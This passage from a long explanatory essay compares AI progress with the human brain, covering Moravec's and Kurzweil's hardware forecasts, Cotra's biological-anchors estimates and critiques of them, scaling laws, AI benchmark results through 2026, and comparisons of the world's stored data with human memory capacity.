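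Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

### Kurzweil's hardware dates and his plan for the software

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which he called "conservatively high". The estimate is high because the brain's energy supply limits neurons to an average of about one spike a second or less. Replacing 200 with one gives 10^14 calculations a second.

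Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second for a program that reproduces what each region of the brain does. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, adds that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19.

Kurzweil thought that the growth of computing power was itself accelerating, because better computers help people design the next ones and the industry spends more each year. In the appendix, he fitted this formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

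calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives an exponent of 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or about 16, so $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations a second. In the 2001 essay, he expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010 and personal computers to match one around 2020. He argued that an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would matter little. At one doubling a year, an estimate ten times too low would delay the date by about three years.

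Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and has kept to that date. He told O'Keefe that he had "consistently said 2029" (*Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013), and he repeated the date to Science Friday after publishing a new book in 2024. His criterion for human-level AI was the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass as a person in conversation.

Kurzweil did not claim that hardware would be enough. His essay calls it "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software forecast as the more controversial one. His main argument for it was that scientists would copy the brain's methods:

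- The resolution of brain scans and the amount of data from them were doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data.
- The brain's initial design has to fit in the human genome, which is about a billion bytes and shrinks to about 100 million without its repetitions. Each region also repeats the same patterns, so engineers could learn its methods without copying every connection.
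- Lloyd Watts had already built a model of part of the hearing system that could locate and identify sounds in real time.
- By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan a living brain from inside its capillaries.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that Kurzweil expected understanding of the brain to grow fast, but never measured its growth in a way that would show whether it would arrive in time for the hardware. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding would grow so fast. More data doesn't necessarily bring a proportional gain in understanding, as the incomplete simulations of the worm *C. elegans* show. Computerwoche gives 2025 as Kurzweil's date for simulating an entire human brain, but no simulation yet behaves like one.

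The 2001 essay also describes another route that was much closer to what happened. Kurzweil expected engineers to train neural networks to understand language, so that computers could read on their own in the 2010s and then work through all the world's literature. But he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he attributes AI's breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data.

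### When the hardware arrived

The date of parity depends on how much the machine is allowed to cost. Moravec excluded supercomputers because he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He set the threshold at $1,000. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought this far too strict. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a computer that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million.

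| Who can afford it | 10^14 operations per second | 10^16 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the fastest supercomputer | 2005 | 2011 |
| Employer of a person on $100 an hour | about 2009 to 2011 | by about 2020 |
| Buyer with about $1,000 | 2018, at 16 bits | not yet |

The supercomputer dates are based on the Linpack scores of BlueGene/L and the K Computer. Supercomputers did not reach Kurzweil's original estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second until 2013, three years later than he predicted.

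To estimate an employer's hourly cost, Grace converted Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Prices were falling tenfold roughly every four years, so she calculated that the cost had dropped below $100 an hour in about 2009. Without the conversion, the date would have been about 2011. Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second still cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015. By 2020, a hundred V100 chips at $10,000 each could supply that much computing power for $1 million, or about $38 an hour over three years.

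Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card priced at $999 and up, reached about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2018. That is its peak speed at 16 bits, and it is about eight times slower at 32 bits. It has only 11 gigabytes of memory, about 9,000 times less than Moravec thought necessary. His forecast for processing speed was good, and perhaps slightly late, but $1,000 still doesn't buy the amount of memory he called for.

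Kurzweil's price forecast was less accurate. His formula implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His 2024 book gives the actual increase as about 11,200 times, a twentieth of that, which means computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months instead of every year. If the formula was right for 2005, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^14 calculations a second in 2023 and, at the same rate, would buy 10^16 in about 2029.

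Even 11,200 may be too high. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book, the last points on Kurzweil's chart are Google's AI chips, which customers can only rent. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) found that computing prices had recently been taking 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold.

The review also notes that Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14. This hundredfold cut more than offsets the twentyfold shortfall in hardware, so by his new figure $1,000 bought hardware equal to the brain before 2023. Kurzweil has kept the same date, while Moravec, who raised his estimate a hundredfold over his career, moved his date decades later.

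AI was far from human level when computers reached most of these thresholds. In 2005 a driverless car completed a 132-mile desert race. In 2011 the best program in the ImageNet contest, which tests whether software can name the object in a photograph, was wrong about a quarter of the time even with five guesses per picture. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple reasoning. Kurzweil notes in his book that by 2024 language models could write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into computer code.

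Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has not been settled. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. But Kurzweil has a bet on a much harder version of the Turing test, with two-hour interviews.

### Did parity set the date?

From about 2010, computing at Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10^14 operations per second, cost no more than hiring a person at $100 an hour. Language models that passed bar exams came more than ten years later. On this view, the hardware was ready before anyone knew what to run on it, so forecasters could infer little from hardware parity about when the software would come.

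The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar objection to such forecasts in 2000, arguing that software was not improving the way chips were and that programs tended to become slower and more bloated as computers got faster. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, also thought software was holding AI back. He wrote in 2019 that a faster computer running a bad algorithm only reaches the wrong answer sooner. But he accepted that faster machines had sped up research by shortening experiments, which is a large part of what Moravec had claimed.

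The same dates can also support Moravec. A lack of computing power in the 1960s made it hard to test early neural networks such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on two graphics cards made for video games. The design dated from the 1980s, but AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest from 26% to 15%. This was only a few years after 10^14 became affordable to an employer, and the big advances in language followed within about a decade. Moravec had predicted that researchers would make old ideas work once they could afford the hardware to try them.

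"Within a decade or two" is a loose test, though. If computing power gets ten times cheaper every four years, it gets 100,000 times cheaper in twenty. Moravec's brain estimate could be too low by that factor and AI would still have arrived within twenty years of parity. AI arriving in that window would support the claim that it needs cheap computing power, but would be little evidence that the amount needed is 10^14.

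The delay after 2010 does not prove that software was the obstacle, because the brain estimate may have been too low. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, enough V100 chips to match a brain cost $10 million in 2020. At Grace's rate of price decline, that computing power would have cost $1 million in 2024, about when AI became useful for a wide range of office work. In 2017, AI Impacts gave only a 30% chance that hardware had already matched a brain at the cost of a person, relying mainly on its communication-method estimate. Grace likewise argues that people could rule out hardware mattering far more than software only if they were sure that parity had passed without much happening.

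### Trading hardware for software

AI Impacts treats hardware and software as partial substitutes. Its benchmark is software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Engineers need less hardware if their software is better than that, and more if it is worse.

For example, suppose a brain's computing power is equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s and the best available program needs 1,000 times as much, or 10^17 FLOP/s, to do the same tasks. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, running the program becomes affordable 12 years after parity. With a program that needs only ten times as much computing power as a brain, the wait is four years. A forecast based on parity alone assumes that the program needs the same computing power as a brain, but neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had a way to measure how much it would need.

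The effect of better methods can be measured for narrow tasks. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that cheaper hardware, at the pace of Moore's law, would have cut the cost only elevenfold over the same period.

More computing power can make up for an inefficient method only once somebody has a method that works. Running Deep Blue's chess program on a computer a billion times faster would not have taught it to hold a conversation. More hardware can still help indirectly by letting researchers test more ideas, but nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find a missing one.

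Running today's methods with the computing power that researchers could afford in 2010 could test whether methods or hardware mattered more. Results nearly as good as today's would show that the methods had been missing, while results that stayed poor until computing power reached recent levels would point to the hardware. The test would have to include training as well as use, because Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers 1,000 times more powerful than the robots' own.

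AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) suggests asking researchers whether extra hardware had let them do previously impossible tasks as well as improve performance on old ones. It would also help to know how long successful methods had existed before machines could run them. Convolutional networks existed for more than twenty years before AlexNet, which favours Moravec's view. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was introduced in 2017 and was in wide use within about two years. Its history fits McCarthy's view better, although its inventors chose the design partly because it runs well on chips that do many calculations at once.

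## Training runs measured against a human lifetime of brain activity

Moravec and Kurzweil used the brain to estimate the computing power needed to run a mind, a rate measured in FLOP/s. But a trained network takes far more computation to produce than to run, and a person needs decades of brain activity to become a competent adult. Forecasters who expected AI to come from training therefore began to estimate the total computation needed to produce a mind, measured in FLOP.

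The most detailed attempt was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and then when someone could afford it. According to Epoch AI, her approach treats computing power as the main bottleneck, which gives forecasters a quantity they can measure.

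### Six anchors

An anchor is a quantity from biology that serves as a first guess at the training compute. Three of Cotra's six anchors start from a network somewhat larger than a brain and use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per data point × number of data points

She used 10^16 FLOP/s for the first term, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and a median of about 22 trillion data points.

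The second term, which she called the horizon, was her largest uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to master new professions might need years for each result. If a data point takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 30 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. If it takes five years, the result is about 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

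The table lists the six anchors and the probability Cotra gave each. The figures for the genome and medium-horizon anchors follow from her typical inputs.

| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Typical FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32, raised 1,000-fold | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
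| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

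The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough with the methods of 2020.

Simple animals account for more of the evolution anchor than humans do. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a small worm such as *C. elegans*, and performed 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, their combined rate is 10^25 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds that nervous systems have existed, that comes to about 10^41 FLOP. She thought AI developers could use less computation than this, since natural selection works with noisy signals and population sizes in nature aren't determined by computational efficiency.

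Her doubts about the genome anchor came from a calculation about mice. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, at 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. If training needed only one hour-long data point per byte, it would have cost about $2.25 million to train a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new games quickly, but none had succeeded.

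### One lifetime is about 10^24 FLOP

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to their most productive age. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, this comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

LineShine could perform that many operations in about five days at its Linpack speed. The choice of 32 years matters little, since stopping at 18 would cut the total by less than half. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters much more, because the lifetime total changes in proportion to it.

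Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. The table shows how many lifetimes of brain activity each run equals.

| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | FLOP in one lifetime | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 30 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
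| 10^15 | 10^24 | 0.3 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime at every estimate in Carlsmith's range, while training GPT-4 took less at the top of the range. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, training each of the three models took less computation than a brain performs in a week. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, and there seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

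At the central estimate, GPT-4's training used as much computation as twenty human lifetimes of brain activity, but GPT-4 still lacked some of an adult's abilities. Cotra had expected AI to need much more than one lifetime, for several reasons. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 on 200. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, also briefly compared human technology with its natural counterparts. He found that engineered products typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make, but were only 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they used while running.

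Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She still gave the anchor only a 5% chance of being right, mainly because no company had produced transformative AI. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If the anchor were right, a company would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and the profits would have been enormous.

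Later training runs support her doubts. Training Grok 4 took half as much computation as the adjusted anchor, and developers in 2025 also had better methods than in 2020. If improved methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, or 100 times the adjusted anchor. AI has not yet had an effect like that of the industrial revolution, though some of the delay could be due to the time it takes to adopt a new technology.

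People also disagree about whether a lifetime is the right period to count. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader argued that a newborn's brain resembles a network that evolution has already trained, so evolution's computation belongs in the total. Another replied that almost everything a brain knows must come from experience, because the genome is tiny compared with the information in the synapses. At one byte per synapse, even 10^14 synapses hold about 130,000 times as much information as the genome.

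The genome is too small to list the strength of every synapse, but a short set of rules for how to learn could greatly reduce the learning needed, and finding those rules could have taken a very long search. The genome's size therefore doesn't settle how much of that search to count. Depending on how much is counted, the total ranges from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a gap of 17 orders of magnitude that is much wider than the disagreement over the brain's FLOP/s.

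### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that no such calculation can date the arrival of human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, he likens it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. People see the mistake in that prediction at once because they know that cells and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that people find the computing comparison more convincing only because they know less about how each uses computation.

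He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs of the first but almost nothing on the other two. A brain shows how much computation one design needs, and evolution found that design without understanding anything. The same objection applies to counting the computation of evolution, because engineers don't search for designs by repeating 600 million years of evolution from worms.

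Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain performs. Neurons fire so slowly that any task a person does in a fraction of a second has to fit into about 100 consecutive steps, each with many operations at once. A fast chip can do those operations one after another, but many slow units working in parallel often can't reproduce a long chain of steps. This is a good reason to expect that a chip could do some tasks with fewer operations. His other argument, that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows, is weaker. It shows only that each operation uses a lot of energy, not that the brain performs too many of them.

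Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had described the method for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts much of this criticism. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that developers almost certainly won't produce transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error, although Cotra's calculation assumes they will. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. He also concedes that the method ignores both obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, and breakthroughs that could make the giant run unnecessary.

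Karnofsky thinks Cotra's projections still give a rough bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra projects that by 2060 someone will be able to afford to train a model ten times the size of a brain, even on tasks that take an immense amount of computation to attempt once. By 2100, someone could afford to repeat the computation of evolution. Researchers would also have had decades to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060 and significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100. He puts the probability at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

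The energy argument is effective against treating 10^24 FLOP as the point at which AI will arrive, but less effective against Karnofsky's bound. That bound requires only that some known training method keeps working with vastly more computation, not that brains and AI systems use computation in similar ways. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption too. He suspected that a brain-sized network of GPT's design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would work with the methods of 2020. Their underlying disagreement was about how machine learning would behave at larger scales, and the brain offers little evidence on that.

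### Why the forecast was too slow

Cotra's original forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's *Two-year update* raised the chances to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Her reasons came from outside neuroscience, and the main one was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could then develop the rest. AI research also suits short horizons, since a programmer can test code within minutes. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, and she found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by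 a factor of nearly ten.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet but chose a slower rate than theirs because a narrow test might exaggerate progress. She acknowledged that she had researched this part of her model least. Epoch AI later estimated the factor at about 3.

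"Effective compute" combines the growth in computation with the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's figures give 10.7. Over six years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200 and the second by about 1.5 million. John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which moved its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

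Errors in the brain estimate shift the forecast less when effective compute grows faster. A brain estimate ten times higher implies a model ten times larger, which also needs more data, so training compute rises by a factor of roughly 100. Moving from the low end of Carlsmith's range to the high end raises it by a factor of about 10^8. That delays the forecast by 14 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about 8 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

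Alexander also thinks events have so far gone against Yudkowsky's expectation of a new approach to AI, since developers have made most progress by scaling up existing methods. But he credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before the 2050s. Nobody is known to have trained a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, so the prediction that GPT's design would level off before reaching the size of a brain remains untested in its original form.

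Some forecasters no longer rely on comparisons with the brain. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the tasks that AI systems can already complete. The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This differs from Cotra's horizon.

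Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated this measure too. In January 2026, she forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) now expects more than 100 hours by December. She also gives a 10% chance that AI will fully automate AI research this year, but thinks this is much more likely in the following three to five years.

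### How closely capability follows computation

The best evidence that more training compute produces better AI comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and compared their loss. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows. They found that

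loss is proportional to C^-0.05,

where C is the training compute and developers choose the best model size for it. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. A thousand times as much reduces it by 29%.

OpenAI later used a law of this kind to accurately predict GPT-4's loss before training had finished, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This is much stronger evidence than any comparison with a brain, because it comes from systems of the same kind and the forecast could have failed.

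However, loss measures only how well a model predicts text. No one can tell from an 11% reduction whether the model can now find a mistake in a proof. OpenAI could also predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but it reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

Developers can also divide the same amount of computation differently between model size and training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text and did better on most tests. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training each model took a little over half the computation of a human lifetime.

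Hoffmann's result complicates the comparison with people. Readers of Cotra's *Two-year update* pointed out that a brain can't easily get more data without a longer life. It may therefore have evolved to be larger than it would need to be with unlimited experience. In that case, a much smaller network with more data could match it, and an AI system would need less computing power than the brain has. One commenter disagreed, arguing that human-level intelligence consists largely of learning quickly from few examples, which larger networks do better. If so, a small network might match what people know but not how fast they learn.

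Better algorithms weaken the connection further. Alexander cites a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, developers in 2026 need about a 700th of the computation they needed in 2020 for the same result. A model as good as GPT-3 would then take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train instead of 3 × 10^23. Its training would shrink from 0.3 to 0.0004 lifetimes of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, although the model would be equally capable.

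The rate is uncertain. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues combined results from many benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates of the yearly gain were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. According to Alexander, measured rates can differ tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found most of the easy improvements for older tests such as ImageNet.

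More capable models don't always take more compute to train, either. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) offers a likely explanation. OpenAI probably did not start from a much better pretrained model (one that had learned to predict text). It seems to have expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

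Since 2024, developers have also let models use more computation on each answer by writing out long chains of reasoning first, much as a person does better with an hour for a problem than with a minute. Training compute doesn't include this work, just as a person's education doesn't include that hour.

The software around a model can affect its performance as much as training compute does. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which players have to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The training compute was identical in both tests, so it can't explain the 37-point difference.

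### What AI systems could do in late 2026

On some difficult tests, the best AI systems now do better than almost any person. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it too easy to measure further progress.

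AI has made similar progress in programming, though its limits there are clearer. According to Cotra, METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. With so few long tasks, the model's time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

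Systems can sometimes do far larger jobs if the result is easy to check. Cotra mentions agents that wrote an imperfect web browser or compiler, work that would take one person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) finds that AI does best on large software projects that need few new ideas. An agent can use a program to check each attempt within minutes and keep correcting its work. In Cotra's 2020 terms, these are long projects made of short-horizon tasks.

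Research gives less clear feedback, and AI systems are correspondingly weaker at it. Cotra thinks they still have worse research judgment and creativity than human researchers. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* on two questions from unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

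OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to investigate. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully still needed a person to step in.

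## The world's stored data against human memory and human numbers

People also compare machines with brains by how much they store. The popular claim that the data online has outgrown the human population is true but almost meaningless. Another popular claim is that this data has outgrown human memory, which could be true or false because published estimates of one person's memory capacity differ by a factor of 60 billion.

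### Comparing bytes with people

A byte can hold one letter of English text. There are a little over 8 billion people, so about 8 gigabytes of data contain one byte for each person. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage can hold about 16 bytes for each person.

Whether the world's data storage capacity outnumbers its people depends on the unit used to measure it. Hilbert and López estimated that the world could store 295 exabytes (2.95 × 10^20 bytes) in 2007. That is 295 billion gigabytes, or about 45 for each person alive then. It is also 295 million terabytes, or about one for every 22 people.

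Web pages and devices can at least be counted individually, but these counts don't measure anything about brains. In 2008 Google announced that it had found a trillion different web addresses, about 150 per person. Mobile phone subscriptions also outnumber people, because many people have more than one.

Most published comparisons divide the data among people. *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), the University of Southern California's announcement of Hilbert and López's study, compared each person's share of the 2007 total to a galaxy with one star for each bit. This is about right, since each share was 45 gigabytes, or 360 billion bits, and the Milky Way has roughly 100 to 400 billion stars. Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* expressed the same share as 61 CD-ROMs.

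In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) compares the world's data, about 2 × 10^23 bytes, with the memory of one brain, 10^15 bytes, and gives a ratio of about 100 million. The comparison appears only in a footnote because his argument is about processing.

### What the world stores and what it only produces

Hilbert and López's storage count ranges from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard drives and memory cards. It rises from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 295 exabytes in 2007, which they later revised to 309. They measured how much the devices could hold, so the total includes empty space and duplicate copies.

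Hilbert and López also adjusted for compression, which shortens a file by removing data that can be reconstructed from the rest of it. Video compresses especially well because most of each frame is the same as the one before. For example, they counted a megabyte of uncompressed video from 1986 as 0.017 megabytes, because the methods of 2007 could shrink it to a sixtieth of its size.

More recent claims usually cite the "global datasphere", an estimate by the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC). In *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), gives the latest figure as 6.9 petabytes (6.9 × 10^15 bytes) per second in 2025, or about 218 zettabytes (2.18 × 10^23 bytes) over the year.

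An official Chinese report implies a slightly lower total. According to *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB* (张, 2026), China produced 52.26 zettabytes in 2025, or 27.44% of the world's data, which would put the world total at about 190 zettabytes. Both world totals exceed the 175 zettabytes that IDC forecast for 2025 in a 2018 report for the hard-drive maker Seagate.

The datasphere is a flow, which IDC (2025) defines as the data that people and machines create, capture, replicate and consume in a year. If a million households stream a 5-gigabyte film, they add 5 petabytes to the datasphere, even though no new film has been made. Photos and video account for much of the total. Playtech's *Omenirea va ajunge la 144 de zettabytes de fotografii și videoclipuri* (2026) reports an IDC estimate of 144 zettabytes of photos and video for 2026, including streams, broadcasts and copies.

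Very little of this data survives. IDC estimated in *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* that the world created or replicated 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2% of the new data into 2021. The world's storage devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes in 2020. This roughly agrees with Hilbert and López's total, which would have reached 5.6 zettabytes by then at the 25% yearly growth they had measured. IDC expected storage capacity to grow by 19.2% a year, to about 16 zettabytes in 2025, a thirteenth of the data created or replicated that year. China had 2.53 zettabytes in storage at the end of a year in which it produced 20 times as much.

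Most of the datasphere can't be looked up online, so its size overstates the size of the internet. It includes data from security cameras, factory sensors and company backups, most of which never appears on a website. Text takes up especially little space. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the compressed text of the English Wikipedia at about 12 gigabytes in 2018, growing by 1 gigabyte a year.

### Three ways to measure human memory

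In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people keep in long-term memory. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later answered questions about the material. For example, a person who always picks the right answer out of four has retained 2 bits per question, if someone who never saw the material could only guess.

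The experiments suggested that people retain at most about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day would accumulate about 3 billion bits in 70 years. Landauer allowed for forgetting in some of his calculations, and concluded that people remember roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

This directly measures what people can show they remember, but it probably leaves a lot out. Tests of words and pictures don't measure how much information it takes to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk. The brain may also need far more than 10^9 bits of physical storage to hold 10^9 bits of content, for instance if it keeps spare copies in case cells die.

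The second method estimates how much data synapses could hold. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume one bit for each of 5 × 10^14 synapses, or about 60 terabytes. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the number of bits per synapse from electron microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets them.

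The synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size, although synapses across the tissue varied about 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable sizes. Larger synapses are stronger, so size can store information, and 26 sizes can store log2(26) = 4.7 bits. In 2024 members of the same group used a different calculation and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Sharma cites the 2015 result as 4.7 "states" per synapse, but 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits.

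When the 2015 study came out, its co-author Terrence Sejnowski said that the brain could hold at least a petabyte, roughly as much as the World Wide Web. At 4.7 bits per synapse, even 10^15 synapses would hold only 0.59 petabytes, and 10^14 would hold 59 terabytes. The calculation assumes that a few pairs of synapses in a rat are typical of the human brain.

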